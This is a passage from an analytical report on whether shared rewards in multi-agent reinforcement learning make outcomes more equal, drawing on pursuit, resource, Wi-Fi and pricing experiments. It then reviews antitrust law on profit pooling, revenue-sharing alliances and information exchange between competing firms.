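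VDN-SAC would still rank above IQL-SAC on equality if all operators faced the same modest cost, but it might not if costs differed between operators, as in Schmalensee's model.

### The legal objection

Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues set VDN-SAC apart from the other methods because they consider shared rewards "often impractical in real-world settings due to legal and regulatory constraints". They repeat this point in their discussion of equality and their conclusion, but do not name any statute, court decision or regulator. They also do not explain why using a shared reward in training should count as coordinating prices.

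They also apply the objection unevenly, ruling out VDN-SAC but not MADDPG or MAAC, whose critics use information from all the operators during training. In the 2026 study, Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues go further and state that regulation prohibits direct information exchange between competitors. Yet RACHE trains each operator's critics on summaries of what every operator observes, including its private ticket sales. RACHE's agents act separately after training, but VDN-SAC's agents do too.

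## Do other experiments agree that shared rewards equalise outcomes?

Mostly they do not. In two experiments that changed only the reward, sharing it raised the group's total but left members with very unequal shares. Two pricing studies look more favourable to sharing, but neither clearly compares shared and independent rewards.

### Two herders and a catcher

In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. The evader followed a fixed rule, heading for the widest gap between pursuers at a constant speed of 1. The pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training episodes, so at first each could catch the evader alone, but later they had to work together. A capture earned 50 points, and each step without one subtracted 0.1.

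All the pursuers learned separately with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG builds on. In one condition, every pursuer received the sum of the three rewards, while in the other, each received a reward only for its own captures. The pursuers trained the same way in both conditions, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reward, unlike the railway comparison between VDN-SAC and IQL-SAC.

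Teams with the shared reward maintained their capture rate even when the pursuers moved at half the evader's speed. With individual rewards, the capture rate dropped quickly once the pursuers were no faster than the evader. A straight chase no longer works at those speeds, and a pursuer with an individual reward gains nothing by driving the evader towards a teammate.

The shared-reward teams succeeded by specialising. Two pursuers herded the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures in tests at speed 1. All three had identical abilities, and training determined which one became the catcher. A shared reward makes herding worth as much as catching. This allowed the teams to catch a faster evader, but it also gave the pursuers no reason to take turns. If each capture rewarded only the pursuer that made it, the same behaviour would leave two of the three with little reward.

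Capture counts don't fully show who did the work, because the herders made the captures possible. The finding is therefore about who collects the prize, and the equality score for railway operators measures the same thing.

### How to measure fairness within a team

Grupen and colleagues consider a team fair if knowing which pursuer is which tells us nothing about the rewards. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

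$$I(R; Z) = H(R) - H(R \mid Z)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $Z$ is the pursuer's identity, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Zero means perfect team fairness.

Suppose exactly one of three pursuers makes the capture in each episode, and we pick a pursuer at random. The chance that it made the capture is one in three, so the uncertainty about whether it did is 0.92 bits. If the same pursuer always makes the capture, knowing which pursuer we picked removes all of that uncertainty, and the mutual information between identity and capture is 0.92 bits. It is 0.36 bits if one pursuer makes 80 per cent of the captures and the others 10 per cent each, and zero if each makes a third.

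Grupen and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts a team that never catches anything as perfectly fair. This partly explains why even the specialised teams scored well at low speeds. Individual rewards did not guarantee fairness either, since teams trained on them became less fair at speeds between 0.9 and 0.6.

### Why identical policies restore fairness, and what they cost

Grupen and colleagues' remedy, Fair-E, gives all the pursuers the same policy parameters. The team's joint policy $\pi$ is then equivariant, which means that swapping pursuers in the state $s$ swaps their actions in the same way:

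$$\pi(\sigma \cdot s) = \sigma \cdot \pi(s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the swap. Suppose that pursuer 1 catches the evader from some starting position. If pursuers 1 and 2 exchange places at the start, the chase unfolds as before with their roles exchanged, and pursuer 2 makes the capture. When both starts are equally likely, the two pursuers make equally many captures in the long run. A single episode can still have only one catcher.

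The proof assumes that the agents have the same abilities and that each is equally likely to start in any position. Railway operators with different routes meet neither condition, so giving them all the same pricing policy would not equalise their profits.

Fair-E divided captures much more evenly, but its success rate fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9. Slow pursuers need to specialise, but identical policies rule out permanent roles. A pursuer could still take a role based on its position, but the Fair-E teams did not recover the lost success that way.

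A softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own policy and adds a penalty for heading in a different direction from its teammates. For two pursuers with headings $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left[1 - \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)\right]$$

which is zero if they head the same way and $2\lambda$ if they head in opposite directions. With $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, teams kept their success rate up until speed 0.7 in exchange for a small loss of fairness. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, they did no better than under Fair-E. Across all the settings, fairness cost little or nothing down to a speed of 0.8 and became increasingly expensive below it. How far a shared reward has to divide a team therefore depends on how much the task demands specialisation.

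### The agent left with the poorest resource

Maisonhaute and colleagues ran another controlled comparison to demonstrate MARLKIT, their software framework for replacing one part of a multi-agent system while keeping the rest. Three agents collected resources worth 0, 3, 5 or 30 points from sites with limited stock, and lost up to 1.5 points for travelling. Each agent learned independently through Q-learning. Only the reward changed between conditions, and each condition had ten runs with different seeds.

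When every agent received the average of all the rewards, the group earned the highest total and collected the most resources. But one agent always ended up with the resource worth 3. If the other two took the resources worth 5 and 30, the equality score for a round would be 0.53, where the minimum for three agents is 0.33. With independent rewards, the agents earned the lowest total and collected the fewest resources, but their rewards were better balanced.

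This is game B with a third agent, and the shared reward makes the agents settle on different resources. Another reward, which penalised agents for requesting too much, produced a total between those of the other two. With this penalty, two agents competed for the resource worth 30 and the third took the one worth 5.

Maisonhaute and colleagues found that the shared reward increased inequality when they measured fairness by the lowest reward that any agent collected *before* averaging. This result is evidence against the claim, which they too make, that fairness is irrelevant in fully cooperative settings.

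### Networks and social dilemmas

Wi-Fi access points face a similar problem when they interfere with each other on the same channel. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025) tests three rewards on three access points, one of them in a spot with heavy interference. Throughput here is the share of time slots in which an access point transmits successfully, so the total for the three can exceed 1.

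With a shared reward for the number of successful transmissions, total throughput reached about 1.8, but the badly placed access point hardly transmitted. A second shared reward gave more credit when the successful access point had recently transmitted little. Total throughput fell to 1.6, and the badly placed access point still got little time on the channel. Every agent received a positive reward whenever any of them succeeded, so the well-placed pair could continue to dominate the channel.

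The third reward added an individual penalty. When transmissions collided, each access point lost points in proportion to its own transmission power, which discouraged the well-placed pair from interfering with the third. The total fell to 1.5, a sixth below the maximum, and the badly placed access point came close to the other two. The experiment shows that a shared reward for total throughput can lead agents to sacrifice the one in the worst position, but it doesn't show what a purely independent reward would do, because the third reward was still partly shared.

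Independent learning can also preserve an early advantage. *Dynamic Multichannel Access via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulates five users of two channels, each adjusting its own transmission policy. Total throughput came close to the maximum of 2, but the users' shares depended on who gained access to the channels at the start. A rule favouring users with low past throughput equalised throughput at 0.23 per user but reduced the total to 1.15.

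The largest set of controlled comparisons contains no results on equality. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained independent PPO on nine games in which selfish behaviour harms the group. The shared reward led to higher returns than individual rewards in all nine. In a version of the apple-gathering game Harvest, the return was 420 with the shared reward and 67 with individual rewards.

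In another of the games, Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, but only picking apples earns a reward. The return was 0 with individual rewards, because nobody cleaned, and 970 with a shared reward. At least three agents have to clean before any apples grow, so the best plan may well be for some agents to clean while others pick apples. Guo and colleagues count the cleaned stretches of river but do not report how the apples were divided.

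They also tested rewards between the two extremes. When each agent valued another agent's reward half as much as its own, the return in Clean Up rose to 1,780, well above the result for the fully shared reward. *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar mixture for ride-hailing:

$$r_i = \rho \, \tilde{r}_i + (1 - \rho) \, \bar{r}$$

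where $\tilde{r}_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average over all agents, and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Lowering $\rho$ in steps and recording what each agent earned would be a direct test of whether sharing equalises outcomes.

### Which reward did the pricing agents receive?

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, Hazenberg, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated four sellers, each selling the same five products. They predicted weekly sales with a model fitted to the records of a British giftware retailer. The table gives results, averaged over eight runs, for markets in which all four sellers used the same method.

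| Method | Revenue per seller | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pricing rules | £22,817 | 0.990 |
| MADDPG | £89,861 | 0.882 |
| QMIX | £393,121 | 0.695 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | £997,669 | 0.584 |

QMIX normally uses a shared reward, and here it divided revenue more equally than independent learning did. This appears to support the railway result, but the difference may be due to chance. If the reported spreads are standard deviations across the eight runs, the gap of 0.11 between the two indices is only about 1.4 standard errors.

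It is also unclear whether the sellers shared a reward. Hazenberg and colleagues describe a "shared global reward signal" for QMIX, but their diagram shows a separate network for each product and a separate replay buffer for each agent. The mixing network may therefore have combined the results for one seller's five products rather than those of four rivals. If so, each seller still learned from its own revenue, and the comparison does not test reward sharing between firms.

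The market was unusual because demand hardly responded to price. A seller that raised its price by 10 per cent would lose about 0.7 per cent of its sales and earn about 9 per cent more revenue. Hazenberg and colleagues note that the QMIX and independent agents exploited this by raising their prices over time. Sellers had so little to gain from undercutting each other that there was no destructive price war for a shared reward to stop. The results also contradict the railway pattern, since the methods that took the most money from customers divided it least equally.

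A second comparison is clearer about rewards. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma, 2026) simulated three competing sellers over 24 monthly pricing decisions, with ten seeds per method.

| Method | Average profit | Standard deviation across seeds | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MADDPG | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
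| Independent DDPG | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.78 |

The paper states a global objective, the sellers' mean profit, but describes training in which each agent receives its own profit and maximises its own return. MADDPG and independent DDPG therefore differ in their critics, not their rewards. MAPPO is harder to classify because its sellers share one value function, and the paper does not specify whose profit that function predicts.

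Jain's index was 0.96 with MADDPG's centralised critics and 0.78 with independent ones. If that difference is real, centralised training can make profits more equal while every seller keeps its own reward. Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma gives no spread for the index, so its reliability is hard to judge. The difference in average profit was 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.42, which is well within the noise.

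Centralised training might therefore partly explain the more equal outcomes in the railway study too, but results from the other railway methods only weakly support this. Two of those methods used centralised critics with separate rewards. Only one of them, MADDPG, had a higher mean equality score than IQL-SAC, and only in one of the two scenarios.

### Where sharing equalises and where it divides

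The table sets the railway result beside the others. "Sharing" means a fully shared reward.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Total result | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues | Railway pricing | Sharing with centralised training, against own revenue with independent learning | 25 to 30 per cent higher with sharing | Higher with sharing |
| Grupen and colleagues | Catching an evader | Sharing against own captures | Far more captures with sharing when pursuers are slow | One pursuer made most captures with sharing |
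| Maisonhaute and colleagues | Collecting unequal resources | Sharing against own reward | Highest with sharing | Lower with sharing |
| *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* | Wi-Fi transmission | Sharing against a partly individual reward | 1.8 against 1.5 | Lower with sharing |
| Guo and colleagues | Nine social dilemmas | Sharing against own reward | Higher with sharing in all nine | Not reported |
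| Hazenberg and colleagues | Giftware pricing | QMIX, possibly shared, against independent learning | Lower with QMIX | Higher with QMIX, but within the noise |
| Neelakanta Pillai Santha Kumari Amma | Retail pricing | Centralised against independent critics, both on own profit | No clear difference | Higher with centralised critics |

The pattern fits games A and B. Sharing equalises outcomes when it stops a contest that hurts some agents more than others, as it may have done for the railway operators. It makes outcomes unequal when the group does best with specialised roles that bring in different amounts. For example, the pursuers needed a catcher, the collectors needed someone to take the poor resource, and the access points together transmitted most when one of them stayed quiet.

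The evidence for the dividing effect is stronger than the evidence for the equalising effect, because the pursuit and resource experiments kept the learning algorithm the same and changed only the reward. The evidence for the equalising effect comes mainly from one railway scenario, in which the mode of training also changed. Specialisation can also be beneficial on a railway network. For instance, total revenue may be highest when one operator sells cheap tickets on the first leg of a journey to fill another operator's expensive trains on the second.

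## Why can competing firms not simply train on their pooled profit?

Villarrubia-Martin and colleagues called shared rewards impractical for competing railways but cited no law. The relevant laws prohibit agreements that restrain competition. Rivals normally have to agree before they can train on their total profit, and the shared reward then removes each agent's reason to undercut the other firm. American courts have ruled against two newspapers that pooled their profits and two airlines that shared revenue. Some training methods also require rivals' private sales data, which can cause legal trouble even when each agent has an independent reward.

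### What the law forbids

The main American rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a firm that promises its goods to one buyer can't sell them to another. Courts therefore apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, most importantly agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Proof of such an agreement is enough to establish a violation, and the firms can't defend themselves by showing that their prices were moderate.

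For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which examines the actual effect on competition. A federal appeal judge, Kayatta (2024), in *United States v. American Airlines Group Inc*, sets out its three steps:

1. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The firms then have to show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a new service.
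3. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have brought the same benefit, or that the harm outweighs it.

The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, if they may affect trade between member states. It also bans concerted practices, in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Price fixing restricts competition by object, so regulators don't have to prove its effects. *Council Regulation (EC) No 169/2009* (2009) applies the ban to railways, including agreements that fix fares, limit services or share out markets.

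Article 101 allows an exception for agreements that improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions must be indispensable, and the firms must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Splitting profits evenly between the firms would not meet the fair-share condition, because that condition concerns consumers.

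### Two newspapers in Tucson

The clearest ruling on profit pooling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), which concerned the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona. Before 1940 the Star and the Citizen had about the same circulation, but the Star sold 50 per cent more advertising space. The Star made an average profit of $25,825 a year while the Citizen lost $23,550, so together they earned little more than $2,000 a year.

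In 1940 the newspapers signed a joint operating agreement. Each kept its own newsroom, and a company they owned equally ran everything else. The company set subscription and advertising rates for both papers, pooled all the profits and divided them by an agreed ratio. The papers and their owners also promised not to enter any competing business in the county.

The agreement ended all commercial rivalry between the papers. Their combined profits before tax rose from $27,531 in 1940 to $1,727,217 in 1964, almost 63 times as much. Tucson grew and prices rose during those years, so the agreement can't explain the whole increase.

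The Court held that the joint rates were illegal per se. It also condemned the pool, because dividing profits by an inflexible ratio "at least reduces incentives to compete" for readers and advertisers. The trial judge, Walsh (1970), in *United States v. Citizen Publishing Co*, had classed all three provisions, including the pool, as illegal per se. Because the papers also fixed prices together, the case does not show for certain how a court would treat a profit pool on its own.

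The owners argued that the Citizen was a failing company. The Court rejected this defence because nobody had tried to sell the paper and it was not about to close. The Star's willingness to share its profits also counted against the owners, since the Star would have had little reason to pay a rival that was about to fail. The same reasoning could count against a strong railway operator that offered to share a reward with a weak one and called the arrangement a rescue.

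Justice Harlan agreed with the result for a different reason. He would have judged the papers' 1953 decision to extend the agreement by 25 years. Both papers had been profitable every year since 1940, so by then they could not claim that one of them needed saving.

Walsh's 1970 order allowed the papers to keep sharing production and distribution, but each could receive only the revenue from its own operations. They could still sell combined advertisements, provided that advertisers could choose to buy separately and that the combined price equalled the sum of the two separate rates minus the actual cost savings. In reinforcement learning terms, the order replaced a shared reward with independent ones.

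Congress soon changed the law for newspapers by passing the Newspaper Preservation Act in 1970. Members had introduced exemption bills before the Supreme Court ruled. The Act lets papers with separate newsrooms set prices jointly and share profits when one of them is in financial distress, but new agreements need the Attorney General's consent. Congress wanted to preserve a second editorial voice in each city. The exemption covers only newspapers, so it would not help railways.

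### From pooled money to a shared reward

A pool with a fixed ratio pays firm $i$

$$y_i = s_i \sum_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the profit that firm $j$ earns and $s_i$ is firm $i$'s share of the pool. Because $s_i$ is a positive constant, any action that raises the total raises every firm's payment. A firm in such a pool therefore ranks its actions in the same order as an agent whose shared reward is the total. In the earlier example, a fare cut earned one operator 3 and cost its rival 4. In an even pool, the cut would lose each firm 0.5, so neither would make it.

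A joint decision to train on total profit comes to resemble an unlawful agreement as follows:

1. The firms act together. Neither can calculate the total without the other's figures, so they have to agree on what to report, how often, and to whom.
2. The reward changes what the agents learn, because undercutting the other firm no longer pays.
3. Higher prices are a foreseeable result, since passengers paid more under the shared reward in the railway study.
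4. The agents then set fares separately, but with policies that they learned from a jointly chosen objective.

The firms would have a weak defence in American law if they argued that they never agreed on a fare. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court applied the per se rule to oil companies that had propped up petrol prices by buying surplus supplies, although they had not agreed on a specific price.

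Training on pooled profit does not transfer money between the firms, so each firm still keeps only what it earns. In Game A, the firms earn 6 and 5 if both keep their prices high. If firm 1 cuts its price, it earns 8 and firm 2 earns nothing. Firm 1 therefore gains by cutting its price, even though the pooled profit falls from 11 to 8.

| | Both prices high | Firm 1 cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's income with an even profit pool | 5.5 | 4 |
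| Firm 1's income with a shared reward only | 6 | 8 |
| Reward of firm 1's agent, if shared | 11 | 8 |

In the pool, firm 1's owners lose money if they cut the price. If the firms share only the training reward, firm 1's agent still avoids the cut, but its owners could earn 8 instead of 6 by secretly retraining it on their own profit. A shared reward therefore doesn't remove the owners' incentive to cut the price.

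This makes it less stable than a profit pool, but not necessarily more lawful. Members of an ordinary price-fixing cartel are tempted to cheat in the same way, and under the per se rule their agreement is illegal even if some of them do. Cheating would matter more under the rule of reason, where a plaintiff has to prove harm to competition.

The comparison with Tucson is an analogy, because the newspapers shared real money and had no learning agents. How far it holds probably depends on what else the firms do together. If two rivals connected their pricing agents to a common reward and offered passengers nothing new, the arrangement would look much like price fixing. A court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason if the reward were part of a wider venture with joint services.

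### The Northeast Alliance

American Airlines and JetBlue formed a wider venture of this kind in July 2020. Their Northeast Alliance covered most of their flights in and out of Boston and New York, where they had competed on 29 non-stop routes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, their combined market share was between 30 and 96 per cent on 23 of those routes.

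The airlines planned schedules together, pooled airport gates and take-off slots, and shared revenue. They wanted to reach "metal neutrality", which means that neither airline minds whose aircraft a passenger flies on. Kayatta describes the formula in words, which in symbols become

$$y_i = b_i + k_i \Big( R - \sum_j b_j \Big)$$

Here $b_i$ is a base amount that reflects airline $i$'s performance in the most recent year, $R$ is the pooled revenue, and $k_i$ is the airline's share of the alliance's capacity.

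Suppose the base amounts are 60 and 40, the pool holds 120, and the first airline provides 70 per cent of the capacity. The airlines divide the extra 20 in proportion to capacity, 14 to the first and 6 to the second, so they receive 74 and 46. Once the base amounts are set, these payments stay the same whichever airline sold the tickets. An airline could still gain by adding capacity, but the two were planning their capacity together.

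The federal government, six states and the District of Columbia sued in 2021. After a month-long trial, the district court ruled in May 2023 that the alliance violated section 1. It found that the airlines had divided at least 13 routes between them, with one airline leaving each route to the other. On routes that both still served, they had stopped scheduling competing flights at the same time of day. Passengers had fewer flights or fewer choices on several routes, including some busy ones.

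The airlines aimed for one alliance carrier per route wherever possible, which resembles the specialised roles that a shared reward produced in the pursuit experiment. When competitors divide routes among themselves, courts call it market allocation, which is normally illegal per se. The district court used the rule of reason instead because the plaintiffs had not brought a per se claim.

The alliance failed at every step of that test. The court accepted at most one benefit, more flexible rewards for frequent flyers, and considered it far smaller than the harm. It also found that the airlines could have achieved their aims through a looser arrangement. In July 2023 it barred them for ten years from making any substantially similar agreement with each other to share revenue or coordinate routes.

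JetBlue ended the alliance, and American appealed alone. The appeal court upheld the judgment in November 2024. American argued that joint ventures are not usually unlawful, but Kayatta replied that "one could describe price fixing as a joint venture". Courts look at the terms and effects of an agreement, so competing firms would gain little by calling a shared reward a research collaboration or a technical standard.

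Two of the defences that Kayatta rules out are directly relevant to shared rewards. Firms can't justify fixing prices or dividing a market by arguing that this gives weaker competitors a "fair" share of the trade, so a high equality score between operators would not excuse an agreement that restrained competition. Firms that stop competing in one respect also can't defend themselves by saying that they will still compete on price. The airlines' contract let each airline set its own fares, much as VDN lets each agent act alone after training.

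Sharing revenue also did not benefit the two airlines equally. The district court found that the alliance raised JetBlue's operating costs and made it lose valuable slots at London Heathrow. At the end of 2021, JetBlue owed American more than $200 million under the formula, although it was a much smaller company. American accepted $27 million. The court took this as a sign that the partners would also ignore the contract's safeguards for competition.

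An alliance can therefore stop two firms competing even when little of the promised money changes hands. This weakens the argument that a shared reward is harmless because it moves no money. But the court relied heavily on the joint schedules and the loss of flights, so its judgment does not establish that sharing revenue would have been unlawful without them.

American asked the Supreme Court to decide whether reduced competition between two partners is enough to satisfy the first step of the rule of reason, without evidence that prices rose or output fell across the market. The Court declined on 30 June 2025, and Justice Kavanaugh would have heard the case (SCOTUSblog, *American Airlines Group Inc. v. United States*, 2025). The refusal leaves the judgment in place without endorsing its reasoning. The appeal court had not answered the question either, because the trial judge had found that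 output fell.

The Northeast Alliance's effect on fares is still in dispute. Law360's *American, JetBlue Oppose Class Cert For Northeast Alliance* reports that passengers are suing both airlines, which deny that there is evidence of higher fares. A simulation would not settle such a dispute between railways, because the answer depends on which fares are the baseline.

### Private data as a second obstacle

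Competitors can also restrict competition by exchanging information. If an operator knows how many seats its rival has left, it can predict the rival's next fare and has less reason to compete for the remaining passengers. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how Article 101 applies to cooperation between competitors, include a chapter on such exchanges.

The guidelines treat information about prices, costs, sales and capacity as potentially sensitive, especially if it is recent and identifies individual firms. An exchange that reveals future prices can be a restriction by object. Firms can also break the rules by passing data through a third party, such as the supplier of a shared pricing tool. If a firm receives a rival's sensitive information and stays in the market, EU courts presume that it takes the information into account. Public information is much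 less of a problem, so an agent may watch its rivals' advertised fares.

This affects training methods in which each agent keeps its own reward. MADDPG's critics, for example, normally use rivals' private ticket sales and pricing policies. A pricing policy sets a price for every situation the agent may face, so sharing it with a rival could reveal more about future prices than sharing a planned price list would.

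The firm does not always need real data about its rivals, though. It could build a simulator with invented competitors and train its own agent there with a centralised critic. The critic would use all the information in the simulation but nothing confidential from the real market. In Lowe and colleagues' variant, agents estimate each other's policies, so they don't need to exchange them, but the critics still use the other agents' observations.

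| Training arrangement | Does the reward discourage undercutting? | What private data do the firms exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| IQL on own profit | Not by design | None |
| MADDPG on own profit, with simulated rivals | Not by design | None |
| MADDPG on own profit, with real rivals | Not by design | Ticket sales, and possibly policies |
| Independent learners on total profit | Yes | Profits, at least as a total |
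| VDN or QMIX on total profit | Yes | Profits and the agents' values; QMIX also needs the full state |

Combining profit figures can make them less sensitive if there are more than two firms. With three, each firm can work out only the sum of the other two firms' profits, but that sum may reveal one firm's profit on a day when the other runs no trains. Using old data would also help, since last year's bookings reveal little about tomorrow's fares, but agents that keep learning in the market need new figures every day.

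An independent intermediary could collect the profits, run the training and return only the finished agents. Encryption could hide each firm's figures from the intermediary. These precautions would reduce the exchange of information, but they would not make a shared reward acceptable, because the agents would still learn not to undercut each other. If the rewards were independent, the precautions could remove the main concern about centralised critics, although firms would still run a risk by letting one supplier train all their agents.

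### Where firms may share a reward

A single owner can train all its agents on their total profit. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under section 1 of the Sherman Act. EU law likewise treats companies under common control as one undertaking for this purpose. A national railway with a premium brand and a budget brand could therefore use VDN for both. The same might apply where a public authority keeps all the fare revenue and pays operators a fixed fee, because only the authority's income depends on fares.

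Merger law may stop competing firms from merging to solve the problem. In Tucson, shareholders of one newspaper, the Citizen, bought another, the Star, in 1965, and the courts ordered them to sell it. A shared reward within one lawful company can also harm passengers as much as one between rivals. In the railway study, a single TD3 agent priced every train and drove all the students away.

**Joint ventures** are more often lawful when the partners contribute different things. A restriction may be upheld if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a venture that benefits competition overall. American had such a partnership with Alaska Airlines on the West Coast, where the two had hardly competed. They shared some revenue between complementary markets, up to a cap and in one direction only. They did not coordinate capacity or schedules, or divide the routes they both flew. The district court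 cited this partnership as the less restrictive model that American and JetBlue could have followed, but it did not have to decide whether the partnership was lawful.

**Approved international airline alliances** can obtain immunity from antitrust law in the United States. Branch (2026) explains in the appeal ruling *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* that an American airline and a foreign one ask the Department of Transportation to approve their venture, and the department may exempt them as far as the approved transaction requires. If the venture substantially reduces competition, the department must refuse approval unless the venture meets a serious transport need or brings important public benefits that a less harmful alternative could not provide.

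Delta and Aeromexico received this immunity in 2016 for a venture that shared revenue regardless of which airline carried the passenger. The department examined 1,687 city pairs. It expected more viable competitors in 15 of them and fewer only in small markets, which together had less than 1 per cent of passengers. It also required the airlines to give up 24 pairs of slots in Mexico City. In 2025 it withdrew the immunity because of conditions at that city's main airport. The appeal court overturned the withdrawal in August 2026 because the department had always looked at the whole network before and had not adequately explained why it now relied on a single airport.

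The Northeast Alliance had no such immunity. The department reviewed it informally and accepted some commitments from the airlines, but left the antitrust questions to the Department of Justice. Similar revenue-sharing agreements between airlines can therefore receive opposite legal treatment, depending on whether a regulator has exempted them.

In *Airline Joint Ventures and the Single Market Rule*, the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2026) contrasts American merger law, which condemns harm in any one market whatever the benefits elsewhere, with the approach of the Department of Transportation, which weighs all the routes together. Whether the stricter rule also applies to joint ventures under the Sherman Act is more contentious. Hovenkamp notes that it can block transactions that are efficient on balance, which favours weighing all the markets together.

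This question arises in the simulated railway because operators 2 and 3 connect at B but compete on C–D. A reward based on their total profit covers both markets, so any benefit to connecting passengers comes with weaker competition on C–D. Under the strict rule, that benefit would not excuse the harm to competition.

**Firms that do not compete** face less legal risk from a shared reward, because it restrains little or no competition between them. Two operators in distant regions could probably train on their total profit if neither was likely to enter the other's market. But they could not lawfully agree to stay out of each other's markets. The Tucson newspapers' promise to stay out of competing businesses was itself a violation.

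### Connecting trains and European rail rules

The best case for joint pricing on a railway concerns trains that passengers use one after the other. Suppose that the number of passengers who buy a connecting journey is $12 - p_2 - p_3$, where $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the fares of the two operators, and that running the trains costs nothing. Operator 2 maximises $p_2(12 - p_2 - p_3)$, so its best fare is

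$$p_2 = \frac{12 - p_3}{2}$$

The same formula holds for operator 3 with the fares swapped. Both therefore charge 4, so the whole journey costs 8 and four passengers travel. If the operators set one fare for the whole journey to maximise their total revenue, they charge 6, and six passengers travel.

| | Separate fares | One joint fare |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the whole journey | 8 | 6 |
| Passengers | 4 | 6 |
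| Total revenue | 32 | 36 |

Joint pricing helps the operators and their passengers here, because each operator acting alone ignores how its high fare reduces the other's ticket sales. If the two operators instead ran identical rival trains, undercutting could push the fare far below 6, and joint pricing would raise it again. A shared reward can therefore lower fares in one case and raise them in the other.

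European rail law allows some cooperation on connecting journeys. Regulation 169/2009 exempts certain technical agreements from the ban in Article 101 (formerly Article 81). Operators may coordinate timetables for connecting routes, organise successive or combined journeys, and fix inclusive fares for those journeys. They may also agree on a common tariff structure, as long as they do not set the actual rates. The European Commission's web page *Air transport*, which also covers rail, still lists the regulation among the current competition rules.

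The exemption is narrower than the list suggests. An agreement qualifies only if its object and effect are to apply technical improvements or achieve technical cooperation ("merely" to do so, according to the regulation's preamble). A plan to stop two operators undercutting each other on C–D would be hard to defend as technical cooperation because its purpose would be commercial, even though the list includes "substitute" transport operations, which might seem to cover rival trains on the same route. The regulation separately exempts groups of small and medium-sized transport firms, but only in road and inland waterway transport.

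Railways don't receive advance approval under this regulation. They have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and risk having it retroactively declared void if they are wrong.

Operators 2 and 3 could stay closer to the exemption by sharing only the revenue from through tickets between A and C. They would agree on an inclusive fare and a fixed way to split it, such as half each. Each agent could then train on its own firm's profit, including its share of every through ticket. The operators would still compete for passengers from C to D, and their joint ticket would compete with operator 1's direct train. They would need to exchange data about the through tickets but not about their other sales.

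New EU ticketing rules may make such journeys easier to sell. The European Commission proposed the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on rail ticketing* (2026) on 13 May 2026. Agence Europe's *One journey one ticket* reports that the plans would require incumbent railways to show competitors' offers on their own sales platforms and to share commercial and operational data with independent ticket sellers. Transport ministers were still discussing the planned single ticket as of 30 November 2026, according to tip's *EU plant Single Bahnticket* (2026).

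Two operators can have their tickets sold in one purchase without setting fares together or training on their total profit. Their data would go to ticket sellers, not to a rival's pricing agent. That distinction could be less clear if a large railway also owned a ticket seller. According to the European Parliament's *Rail ticketing*, the proposal would add special requirements for railways that provide at least half of a country's passenger services, measured in passenger-kilometres, to prevent such links from distorting the market.

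## Does training on own profit keep agents competitive and lawful?

If each agent learns only from its own firm's profit, the firms don't need the agreement that makes a shared reward hard to defend in court. Prices can still rise, because the agents may learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable. Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay above the competitive level without agreement or communication between the firms, and most competition law does not prohibit it.

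### Why a price cut can stop paying

In game A, agents with independent rewards ended up in a price war because each gained by cutting its price, no matter what the other did. That reasoning applies to a single round, but if the firms compete every day, a cut today can change what the rival charges tomorrow.

Suppose that both firms start with high prices, and that each answers any cut by charging the low price from then on. Firm 1 earns 6 a day while prices stay high. A cut brings it 8 on the first day and 4 on every day after that. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, firm 1 does better by keeping its price high if

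$$\frac{6}{1-\gamma} \geq 8 + \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2. For firm 2, which earns 5 with high prices, 7 on the day it cuts and 1 afterwards, the threshold is 1/3. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, firm 1 can expect 120 from keeping its price high and 84 from cutting it.

Retaliation does not have to last forever to deter a price cut. At the same discount factor, a one-day price war costs firm 1 about 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it gained by cutting. A two-day war costs it about 3.7, which makes the cut unprofitable.

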